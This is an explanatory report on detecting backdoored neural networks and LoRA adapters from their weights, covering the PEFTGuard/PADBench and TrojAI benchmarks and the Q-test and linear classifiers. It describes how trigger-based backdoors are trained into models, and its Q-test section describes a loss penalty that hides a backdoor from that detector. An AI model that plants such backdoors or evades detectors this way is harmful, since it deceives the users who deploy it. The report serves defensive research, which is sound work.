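# Detecting backdoored neural networks from their weights: building the benchmarks and testing zero-shot transfer

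## Backdoors, adapters and classifiers that read weights

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On all other input the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the problem. The risk is greatest when people run models that strangers have trained, which is now common practice. Developers download small add-on files, called adapters, from public repositories and attach them to large language models, and an attacker can upload one as easily as anyone else.

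One proposed defence is a weight classifier. Its builder trains many models, some with backdoors and some without, and fits a classifier that takes a model's parameters as input and returns a score for whether the model is backdoored. Such classifiers have reached near-perfect accuracy on new models made in the same way as their training examples. It is much less certain that they recognise backdoors made in other ways, which is the case a defender faces.

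### A backdoor by example

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained backdoored adapters that make a language model classify film reviews as "positive" or "negative". They inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday" at a random point in some of the training reviews and labelled those reviews "positive", whatever the reviewer thought of the film. The finished model classifies normal reviews correctly, but it answers "positive" when a scathing review contains the sentence.

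The inserted sentence is the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen output. Sun and colleagues kept it at 5%, or 500 examples in a training set of 10,000. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output, and clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that it gets right. An attacker wants both to be high, since users are unlikely to keep an adapter that does its advertised job badly. Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for one such adapter on Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters. This figure is most informative for negative reviews, because a clean model would also answer "positive" to a triggered review that was already favourable.

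A trigger can be a fixed sentence, a rare word such as "cf", a sentence structure or a biblical style of writing. The attacker's target output can also be free text instead of a label. Some of the adapters that Sun and colleagues trained produce toxic replies when the trigger appears, but how often the attack succeeds varies a good deal between adapters. The researchers kept the adapters with low success rates in their collection and labelled them backdoored, because they considered even occasional toxic output a risk. An adapter with this label was therefore trained to have a backdoor, but the backdoor may not work reliably.

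### Adapters and the low-rank update

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. Updating every parameter generally takes enough memory to hold the model several times over, according to *Beyond LoRA* (2026), a post by Hugging Face, the company that runs a large public repository of models called the Hugging Face Hub. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of that memory use by freezing the base model and training only a small set of added parameters, called the adapter.

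The commonest PEFT method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Let W₀ be one weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns an update ΔW, which it writes as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA, so that an input x gives the output y = W₀x + BAx.

Here B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where r is the rank. Every column of BA is a weighted sum of the r columns of B, so the update can shift the layer's output in at most r independent directions. Many implementations also multiply BA by a scaling factor s, which changes the size of the update but not its directions. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) includes this factor in its formula.

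A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full matrix. Adapters usually attach to several matrices. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which relates words to one another and has four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. Llama-2-7B has 32 such layers, so a rank-16 adapter on the query and value projections has 64 pairs of thin matrices and about 8.4 million parameters. *LoRATK* (2024) gives file sizes of about 10 MB for a Llama-2-7B adapter and 14 GB for the full model.

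A user can run the adapter beside the base model or merge the two by adding ΔW to W₀ once, after which the model runs at its original speed. A backdoored adapter's harmful behaviour can survive merging.

### Four relatives of LoRA

LoRA is by far the most common PEFT method in practice. Hugging Face found that 98.4% of the 20,834 model cards (the description pages of models on the Hub) that mention exactly one PEFT method mention LoRA. But Hugging Face's software library supports more than 40 methods, and an attacker may choose any of them. Four close relatives of LoRA matter for detection research because Sun and colleagues included them in PADBench, their benchmark of 13,300 adapters.

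QLoRA stores the frozen base model in a compressed 4-bit format and converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever a computation needs them. The adapter is an ordinary pair of matrices, B and A, stored in 16-bit numbers.

LoRA+ changes only the training procedure. It gives B a much higher learning rate than A, so B moves further at each step. The finished file has the same form as a LoRA file.

DoRA splits a weight matrix into the lengths of its columns, stored as a magnitude vector m, and their directions, stored as a matrix V. It adds BA to V, rescales the columns of the result to unit length and multiplies them by m. The total change to the base weights therefore includes a rescaling of the original columns, which can raise its rank far above r. Reading only BA from a DoRA adapter misses this rescaling.

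AdaLoRA needs a little more background. One can break any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each made of an input direction, an output direction and a non-negative number for the strength of the link between them. This is the singular value decomposition, and the strengths are the singular values. AdaLoRA stores its update in a similar form,

ΔW = PΛQ,

where the r columns of P are output directions, the r rows of Q are input directions, and Λ is a diagonal matrix that holds r strengths. During training AdaLoRA uses these strengths to judge which directions matter, and it changes the rank as it goes, so that some weight matrices end up with more directions than others. A plain LoRA adapter usually has one rank throughout.

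This factorization only resembles a singular value decomposition. Training adjusts P, Λ and Q directly, so the entries of Λ match the singular values of the update only to the extent that the columns of P and the rows of Q each stay orthonormal. Software that expects two factors must also account for the third. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) absorbs Λ into one of the outer matrices, which gives a two-factor product like LoRA's. Dropping Λ by mistake would make every direction look about equally strong, so a detector that relies on singular values would be using the wrong ones.

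### What a defender has to work with

Sun and colleagues cite a count of just over 10,000 adapters on the Hugging Face Hub in January 2024. Liu and colleagues put the number of LoRA adapters there at "hundreds of thousands" in early 2026. Users often merge and deploy these files after a quick sanity check at most, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026).

A downloaded adapter consists of its weights and a short configuration file that names its base model. The defender can read the rank from the matrix shapes, but has no training data and does not know the trigger or the attacker's chosen output, if there is one. Sun and colleagues assume that the defender also does not know the downstream task or the training settings. They assume that the attacker can poison the fine-tuning data and choose any PEFT method, rank and base model, but has no influence once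 the file is public.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from much the same position and also assume that the attacker does not tailor the adapter to evade their detector. (Later work calls this detector WSD, for weight-space detection.) This assumption is reasonable for a first experiment but becomes hard to defend once the detector is public, because an attacker can then test an adapter against it before uploading.

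Even the configuration file may be unreliable. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) sampled 80 public LoRA adapters and checked whether each matched its base model and whether its update was large enough to have an effect. Only six (7.5%) passed, and 66% of those that would load had a base-model mismatch. The sample is small, but it suggests that adapters on a public hub have far more of these faults than those researchers train for a benchmark. Passing the audit is not evidence of safety because, as Aharon and colleagues point out, a backdoored adapter can match its base model and have a large enough update.

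### Reading weights instead of running the model

A defender who knows the trigger can expose a backdoor in seconds by running the model, but blindly searching for an unknown trigger is generally hopeless. The film-review trigger is one of 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Cleverer methods reconstruct likely triggers or look for odd internal activity on test inputs, but they require loading and running every candidate model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that this is too slow for screening thousands of adapters. Reading the weights also lets a repository reject a file before anyone executes it.

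Sun and colleagues compared their weight classifier, PEFTGuard, with four older detectors. On sentiment adapters for RoBERTa-base, a small language model, the older methods reached accuracies of 50%, 50%, 76% and 88%, against 99% for PEFTGuard. Only one of the four, MNTD, could handle an open-ended instruction task, where it scored 51% against PEFTGuard's 100%. These gaps overstate the weakness of detectors that run the model, because one of the methods at 50% came from work on an older type of network, and the other searches for single-word triggers while the attack used a whole sentence. The comparison does show that existing tools are poorly suited to adapters.

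Reading weights also has drawbacks. A weight classifier flags a file without providing a trigger or an example of bad output, so the defender cannot confirm the flag by inspection. The classifier also needs labelled examples, and since nobody labels the backdoored files on public hubs, the defender must first train many clean and backdoored adapters. A detector that reads only the adapter cannot detect a backdoor in the base model.

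The approach rests on the hypothesis that poisoned training leaves a recognisable mark on the weight update. Pitzalis and colleagues argue that this update should differ from that of an ordinary task because a backdoor is a highly specific behaviour, learned from a few influential examples, that has to override what the model would otherwise do. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that learning a simple link from trigger to response will concentrate the update in a few strong directions. Both arguments are plausible, but a harmless adapter trained for a very narrow task could look similar.

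### Weight classifiers and their scores

A weight classifier gives each adapter a score and flags the adapter if the score reaches a threshold τ. The classifier can be very simple. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to 20 numbers and apply logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. PEFTGuard instead feeds the full update matrices into a convolutional network, a type of model first popular for images.

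Suppose a test set holds 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, and the classifier flags 45 of the backdoored ones and 5 of the clean ones. Accuracy, the share of all adapters it labels correctly, is 90%. The true positive rate, the share of backdoored adapters it flags, is also 90%. The false positive rate, the share of clean adapters it flags, is 10%.

On a public hub, the false positive rate would matter most, because nearly all uploads are presumably clean. If 100 out of 100,000 adapters had a backdoor, the classifier above would catch 90 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Accuracy is almost useless here, since a classifier that never flags anything would score 99.9%. Small test sets can't show that the false positive rate is low enough. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no false positives for any of three base models, with 50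 clean test adapters per model, but zero errors in 50 trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false positive rate of nearly 6%.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes shortened to AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores above a randomly chosen clean one. If three backdoored adapters score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the backdoored adapter scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every clean adapter scores above every backdoored one.

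AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored adapters above clean ones. If all clean adapters score between 0.6 and 0.7 and all backdoored ones between 0.8 and 0.9, the AUROC is 1.0, yet a threshold of 0.5 flags every adapter. A defender who knew the labels would move the threshold to 0.75, but one with a single unlabelled file from a stranger can set it only from the scores of earlier adapters. Those scores help only if the new file's score falls in the same range.

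## What benchmarks of whole networks established first

Researchers tested weight classifiers on complete networks several years before large collections of adapters existed. Most of the test material came from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 trained models, roughly half of them backdoored. Research teams competed to identify the backdoored models, and their results show that weight classifiers can work well but that a change of conditions can easily defeat them.

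### How a TrojAI round was made

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task and collection of models. It began with image classification and moved on to text, object detection, malware detection, reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error) and finally large language models. NIST, the US standards institute, built the models with several partners and ran the tests.

For the early image rounds, the test team composed each training picture from a street scene and a traffic sign. To poison a picture, they added a trigger, such as a red polygon, and changed the label. They varied the network's architecture, the number of triggers (up to four per model) and what each trigger did. Some triggers worked on every class of sign, while others worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. If a trigger was meant for a single class, the team also pasted it onto other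 signs without changing their labels, so that the network could not learn to assign every sign with a polygon to the attacker's chosen class. Some triggers were Instagram-style filters that recolour the whole picture, which defeats detectors that search for a small patch.

A detector might mistake a badly trained network's errors for a backdoor. The test team therefore aimed for high accuracy in all models, clean and backdoored, and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed after training to cause errors. The team set aside 28,235 other models, more than it released, because they missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. False positives were still a major problem.

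The language-model rounds show how a benchmark can become too easy by accident. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The poisoned model's training data repeated this phrase so often that the model completed it when given only "mercury", which revealed the trigger. For a later round, the team trained models to answer a triggered question correctly and then shift to advertising a fictional product, with wording that varied from answer to answer.

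Each round had a public training set with labels and a hidden test set, and most had a second hidden set called the holdout. The image round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Competitors never saw the hidden models; they submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines with no network connection. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might have tuned a detector to the test set by trial and error, and the holdout was there to expose this. Reese and colleagues examined several teams' entries in that round and found that many did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout, so the secrecy seems to have prevented such tuning.

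Reese and colleagues estimate that training one of the simpler image models takes 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 1,583 models of the February 2021 round would have taken about 8,000 to 16,000 hours. They were still a tiny fraction of the roughly 900 million different models allowed by the settings that the test team could vary in that round.

The team trained networks from random starting weights whenever it could, and otherwise fine-tuned a public model. This choice matters a lot for weight classifiers because fine-tuned copies of one model stay close to it, so a detector can subtract the original and inspect what changed. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection significantly easier. An adapter gives the defender the same advantage, since its file contains only the change.

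### A signature in the last layer

One of the simplest weight-based detectors, from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021), needs no training set of models. It uses only the last weight matrix of an image classifier, which has one row for each class. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers z, called features, and the network's score for class i is the product of row Wᵢ and z. In most such networks the features are never negative, because the preceding layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

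During training, each example changes row i by

η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z,

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability that the network currently gives to class i. The bracket is positive only when the label is i. Each row of a clean network therefore gains the features of its own class and loses some of the features of every other class.

Now suppose the attacker wants a universal trigger, one that sends an image of any class to the target class t. The poisoned images come from every class but are all labelled t. Most of the original picture is still visible behind the trigger, so a poisoned image's features are roughly z + Δ, where Δ is the trigger's contribution. Training adds features from every class to row t, but each other row gains features only from its own class. Because features are never negative, the extra gains raise the weights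 in row t on average.

To find such a row, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, a test from 1950 for a single outlier in a small sample. Add up each row, sort the sums, and divide the gap between the two largest by the whole range:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

Fields and colleagues use row averages instead of sums, which gives the same Q because every row has the same number of entries. Here is an invented matrix for a network with eight classes and three features, in which class 8 is the attacker's target.

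| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

No single weight in row 8 is unusual, but all three are positive and add up to 0.9, the largest sum of any row. The next largest sum is 0.2 and the smallest is −0.2, so Q = 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the test flags the network and identifies class 8 as the probable target. If row 8 were −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 instead, its sum would be 0.1. The two largest sums would then be 0.2 and 0.1, Q would be 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the network would pass.

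Fields and colleagues tried this on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI's second round. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The result for Instagram filters is less clear because, at a false positive rate of 9%, the paper's text gives 2% missed but its results table gives 16.3%. Fields and colleagues used a different threshold for filters, 0.3, and picked both thresholds from the scores of the models they were testing. A defender who doesn't know the trigger type could not choose between the two.

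The method can also miss a backdoor when the target row's weights start out low. In one age-classification network, the attack raised the target row, but not enough for it to stand out. An attacker who knows about the test can also evade it. Fields and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for any gap between the average weight of the target row and the average of the whole matrix. As they increased the penalty, the outlier disappeared. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%, which an attacker might well accept. The penalty also shifted a large group of weights to almost the same small negative value, but a defender would have to know to look for this anomaly.

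The derivation also assumes a universal trigger. A trigger that works on only one class of image adds the features of only one extra class to the target row, so the signature should be weaker. The Q-test is useless for a classifier with two classes, such as the film-review models of the previous section, because the second-largest sum is also the smallest and Q is always 1. An adapter that changes only the attention matrices leaves the last layer unchanged.

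### Linear classification of weights

A detector can avoid such assumptions by learning from examples how backdoors affect the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason to do this. In TrojAI's eleventh round, the average size of the weight matrices overlapped so much between clean and backdoored models that it predicted no better than a coin toss. This was contrary to the intuition that a backdoored network has larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A standard classifier that received the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes did contain information about the backdoor that was lost in averaging.

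Huster and colleagues went further and treated every weight as a possible clue. They trained a separate detector for each architecture, so that all its input models had the same list of weights. If the models shared a common ancestor, they subtracted the ancestor's weights. The difference is the update ΔW from the previous section, calculated from two full models instead of read from an adapter file. They also divided each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation to remove differences in overall scale.

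A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, but the TrojAI rounds in Huster and colleagues' study had at most 288 training models, so they next discard nearly all the weights. They fit a separate trial classifier to each tensor and keep the 25 tensors that work best on held-out models. Without this step, a huge but uninformative tensor could crowd out a small useful one. They then use each remaining weight as a detector by itself, compute its AUROC, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because the final classifier can give it a negative coefficient. Finally, they fit that classifier, a logistic regression, to the 1,000 selected weights.

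The table gives AUROC by round for this method, the best competing entry on the public leaderboard, and a simpler weight-based detector that Reese and colleagues describe. The simpler detector, from the research institute ICSI, summarises each layer with statistics such as its mean, extremes and singular values, and passes them to a standard classifier. Small differences between the columns mean little because the teams may not have scored exactly the same models.

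| Round | Task | Training models | Linear classification | Weight statistics | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

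These are strong results for such a simple method, especially since Huster and colleagues used one recipe in every round, while their competitors usually tailored a detector to each. The exception is round 13, where linear classification fell to chance. The hidden test models in that round had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models. Only one entry scored above 0.8, and it used trigger inversion, which runs the model to reconstruct a likely trigger.

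TrojAI also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong answers. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers "50%" scores about 0.69. Linear classification scored 1.14 in round 13, so it was often confident and wrong. In round 16 it ranked the models quite well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, so its probabilities, taken at face value, were no better than always answering "50%".

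The method also needs enough training models. Round 9 had 210, but they covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each detector, and many of the detectors did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the test-set models, which the organisers had since released, the average AUROC on the holdout set was 0.77. Their rule of thumb is about 50 training models per detector.

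### Why the order of neurons matters

A weight classifier also faces a difficulty unrelated to backdoors, because many different lists of weights can compute the same function. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden neurons might compute 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x). Swapping the two neurons along with their output weights leaves the output unchanged for every x, but changes the list of weights from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3). A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and training from random weights is equally likely to arrive at any of them.

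Logistic regression learns one coefficient for each position in the list. If a position holds a different neuron in every network, its coefficient doesn't correspond to any consistent feature. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid this problem because they start with the same neuron order and training changes their weights only a little.

Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values within each tensor. Both (2, −1) and (−1, 2) become (−1, 2), so the order of the neurons no longer matters, but the classifier also loses information about where in the tensor each value came from. They tried more elaborate ways of aligning the models, but none was reliably better.

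The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was a good test of this remedy because its organisers trained all the networks from random weights. It had four image tasks, each with 250 labelled training models, half of them backdoored. Huster and colleagues describe the attacks as designed to evade detection, but a classifier that saw only sorted weights still detected them. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on networks that read handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 on a ten-class photograph task, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. These are in-domain results, because the organisers had released labels only for the training models, so the test models had to come from the same collection.

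Neuron order can't explain every result, because unsorted weights already scored 1.0 on the fourth task, a hundred-class version of the photograph task. Sorting can also make detection worse when the models share an ancestor. In TrojAI's eleventh round, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, although the leaderboard score for the whole round stayed at 0.99.

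Another option is to build the classifier so that reordering neurons cannot change its output. Reese and colleagues describe one such design from the research institute SRI. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 using the raw weights, compared with 0.67 for a version that used histograms of the weights. But it scales badly. Analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights took more than the 24 GB of memory on the team's graphics processor.

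MNTD, the older detector that did poorly compared with PEFTGuard on adapters, avoids the problem by classifying models from their responses to a set of queries instead of from their weights. Reordered networks give identical responses. MNTD also learns from many clean and backdoored models, and training adjusts the queries along with the classifier. However, the defender has to run every model.

Adapters for one base model share its neuron order, so they resemble the fine-tuned networks here. They still have a smaller ambiguity, because reordering the columns of B and the rows of A in the same way doesn't change the product BA.

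### Detection under new conditions

Round 13 was one sign that success in one setting may not carry over to another, and Reese and colleagues found a second. They ran detectors submitted to each of three successive image rounds on the models from the other two. Most of the good detectors did clearly worse on those models. One team's entries generalised more broadly with each round, and by the third some of them also did well on the first round's models and reasonably well on the second's. The comparison mixed weight-based detectors with others that run the model, so it can't show how weight classifiers alone would have done.

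Huster and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which they trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing and gave the backdoored ones either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. They fitted the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorted weights and between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting. A weight classifier can therefore recognise a backdoor whose trigger was absent from its training set. However, the experiment changed only the trigger and kept the task and architecture the same, and every attack succeeded on practically all triggered images.

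Training settings may affect detectors' accuracy more than the trigger does. The TrojAI evaluators found many detectors robust to the choice of architecture and source dataset but extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. An attacker can choose these settings freely, and they need not be related to the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but that it becomes much weaker on large models. They attribute this to the spare capacity of a large network with a simple task, which lets training spread a backdoor thinly over many weights. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as models grew. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question answering,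 where their detector did better on two less complex language models than on RoBERTa. Spare capacity is a plausible explanation, but its effect is hard to isolate because a larger model also gives the classifier more features to overfit. Reese and colleagues advise caution about the trend.

The programme could barely test weight classifiers on large language models. Its first round with such models had 12 for training and 12 for testing, far short of the 50 or so that linear classification needs. Those 24 models took up 305 GB, enough space for about 30,000 adapters of 10 MB each.

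## Assembling a benchmark of clean and backdoored adapters

Adapter files are small, so Sun and colleagues could train and store thousands of them for PADBench, which covers seven language models and two models that process images. Pitzalis and colleagues, who used PADBench in 2026 to test their own detector, describe it as the largest collection of its kind.

PADBench is divided into conditions, each containing many clean and many backdoored adapters with the same base model, task, PEFT method and rank. The backdoored adapters in a condition also share the same attack. Ideally, the two groups differ only in the poisoned examples in the backdoored adapters' training data. If the backdoored adapters also had a higher rank or came from a different task, a classifier could separate the groups without learning anything about backdoors.

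### Base model and task data

The base model determines the shape of every matrix in an adapter. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever that shape changes, so adding a base model to a benchmark usually means training a full set of clean and backdoored adapters for it. Sun and colleagues concentrated on Llama-2-7B, which accounts for 9,300 of the 13,300 adapters, and trained 500 for each other base model. They picked the other language models to cover different designs. Most of these write text one word at a time, but RoBERTa-base reads a whole passage and learns by filling in missing words.

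The next choice is what the adapters learn to do. PADBench has five text datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Trigger | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive or negative | Four types | "positive" |
| AG News | Sort news items into World, Sports, Business and Tech | Four types | "World" |
| SQuAD | Answer questions | "no cross, no crown" | "idiot" |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | Follow instructions | "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Toxic text |
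| toxic-backdoors-hard | Follow instructions | A sentence containing "Manchester United" | Toxic text |

IMDB, AG News and SQuAD have known correct answers, which makes it easy to measure how well an adapter does its job and how often the attack works. For IMDB and AG News, the researchers turned classification into text generation by writing prompts that ask the model to reply with the name of the category. The two toxic datasets are closer to how people use chatbots, but success is harder to measure because a reply has no single correct form. Aidan Ewart published both on the Hugging Face Hub, already poisoned, with examples derived from Alpaca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Using them saves work, but the researchers can't choose the trigger. In the "hard" version, the sentence around "Manchester United" varies from example to example.

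PADBench also has two conditions with images. In one, the trigger is a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of the image. In the other, the model answers questions about images, and it answers "BOMB" when the question contains the phrase "no cross, no crown".

### Attacks

Sun and colleagues applied four attacks to both IMDB and AG News. Suppose a news item reports a tennis final and has the correct label "Sports". To poison it, they add one of these triggers and change the label to "World":

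- InsertSent puts a fixed sentence at a random point in the text. The film sentence quoted at the start of the report is an example.
- RIPPLES inserts one of five rare words: "cf", "tq", "mn", "bb" or "mb".
- Syntactic uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite the text so that it opens with a subordinate clause, as in "When the match ended, the champion wept."
- StyleBkd uses a language model to rewrite the text in a biblical style.

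InsertSent and RIPPLES add words to the original text, while Syntactic and StyleBkd rewrite all of it. A detector trained on backdoors triggered by inserted words can therefore be tested on one triggered by style. Many genuine reviews open with a subordinate clause, as the syntactic trigger does, so a crude version of this backdoor would fire on them and reduce clean accuracy. In PADBench, clean accuracy barely drops, averaging 96.9% on IMDB for the syntactic adapters and 97.0% for clean ones.

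A StyleBkd adapter has trained on text rewritten as biblical prose and a clean adapter has not, so a classifier might detect the prose style instead of its link to the attacker's label. TrojAI dealt with a similar problem by pasting some triggers onto other traffic signs without changing the signs' labels. The equivalent here would be to train clean adapters on news items rewritten as biblical prose but labeled correctly. PADBench uses the same clean adapters for all four attacks on a dataset, so none of them are matched to a particular trigger.

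### Poisoning rate

More poisoned examples generally make a backdoor more reliable, but they are easier to notice in the training data and probably leave a stronger mark on the weights. Sun and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples for every attack. Using a single rate makes the conditions easier to compare, but the benchmark then can't show whether a detector would miss backdoors trained at a lower rate.

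Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5% in the benchmark for their detector, WSD, and found that the rate affects the weights. Their example attack makes the model write "HACKED" when the trigger appears. In adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller Meta model, they took the strongest singular direction of one update matrix and listed the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that it promoted most. They then recorded the position in the list of the first token related to "HACK", counting 21 if there was none. Clean adapters averaged 21.0, so no related token appeared in their lists. Poisoned adapters averaged 20.35 at a rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

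This probe therefore barely detected the poisoned adapters at a 1% poisoning rate but detected them fairly easily at 5%. The researchers' classifier still caught every poisoned test adapter, including those at the lowest rate, so a backdoor can be detectable even when its signal in one matrix is weak. But a benchmark that includes only adapters poisoned at 5% may make detection look easier than it would be against an attacker who uses a lower rate.

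### PEFT method, rank and target matrices

The builder must also decide which matrices the adapter changes and at what rank. PADBench's default is LoRA at rank 256 on the query and value projections. For Llama-2-7B, this gives about 134 million parameters, 16 times as many as at rank 16. At two bytes per parameter, one adapter takes 268 MB and a condition with 500 adapters takes 134 GB. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used rank 16, as did *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*.

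When Sun and colleagues varied the target matrices, they adjusted the rank to keep the number of trained parameters constant. Adapters that change only one projection (query, key or value) have rank 512, those that change two have rank 256, and those that change all four have rank 128. This is a sensible way to separate the choice of matrices from the size of the adapter, but rank changes along with the matrices.

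### How many adapters, and how to make them differ

Most PADBench conditions have 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. This is far more than the 50 or so training models that Huster and colleagues recommend for their linear classifier, and it may be more than PEFTGuard needs when the test conditions match the training conditions. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on different numbers of rank-256 LoRA adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard, with a fixed test set. It reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200. However, that condition is easy, and a larger collection also allows a larger test set.

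The adapters in a condition must also differ from each other, or 250 of them would provide little more information than one. LoRA training is partly random, for example in the starting values of the matrices and the order of the examples, but adapters trained on identical data are still likely to be similar. Sun and colleagues therefore trained each adapter on a random subset of the task's data.

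Random subsets can still overlap considerably. If a builder draws 10,000 examples at a time from a pool of 25,000, any two subsets share 4,000 examples on average. The overlap matters most with small datasets. For the WSD benchmark, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 50 clean adapters per base model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Those 50 adapters probably share much of their training data, so they provide less information than 50 independent examples would.

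### Checking that the adapters work

Sun and colleagues measured clean accuracy and ASR for the task-specific adapters. On AG News, average clean accuracy is 94.0% for clean adapters and between 93.8% and 94.3% for backdoored ones, depending on the attack. On IMDB, the largest gap between clean and backdoored adapters is one percentage point, for StyleBkd. On SQuAD, the backdoored adapters score slightly higher than the clean ones, at 66.1% versus 64.7%. Average ASR on these three datasets ranges from 92.7% to 99.8%.

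For the two toxic datasets, the researchers measured only attack success rate (ASR), because a general instruction-following adapter has no single accuracy score. Average ASR varies much more on toxic-backdoors-hard. LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B average 92.6% at rank 256 but 58.5% at rank 8. Flan-T5-XL adapters average 47.9%, and AdaLoRA adapters only 11.2%.

A builder can discard adapters whose attack fails, as TrojAI's builders did with networks that missed their accuracy criteria, or keep them, as Sun and colleagues did. Discarding them ensures that every adapter labelled "backdoored" has a working backdoor, but it removes the weak and partly successful attacks that a defender might meet. Keeping them makes a missed detection harder to interpret, because the missed adapter may have learned almost nothing harmful. Publishing the ASR of every adapter would let users apply their own cut-off,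 but PADBench's main table gives only one average per condition.

Running triggered inputs through the clean adapters also helps, because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's output by mistake, and an ASR means little without this baseline. In a separate experiment on removing backdoors from an IMDB adapter, Sun and colleagues reported a rate of 4.6% without any attack. PADBench's table gives one ASR per condition and no such baseline, which would be particularly useful for judging the AdaLoRA adapters' ASR of 11.2%.

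### Training, validation and test sets

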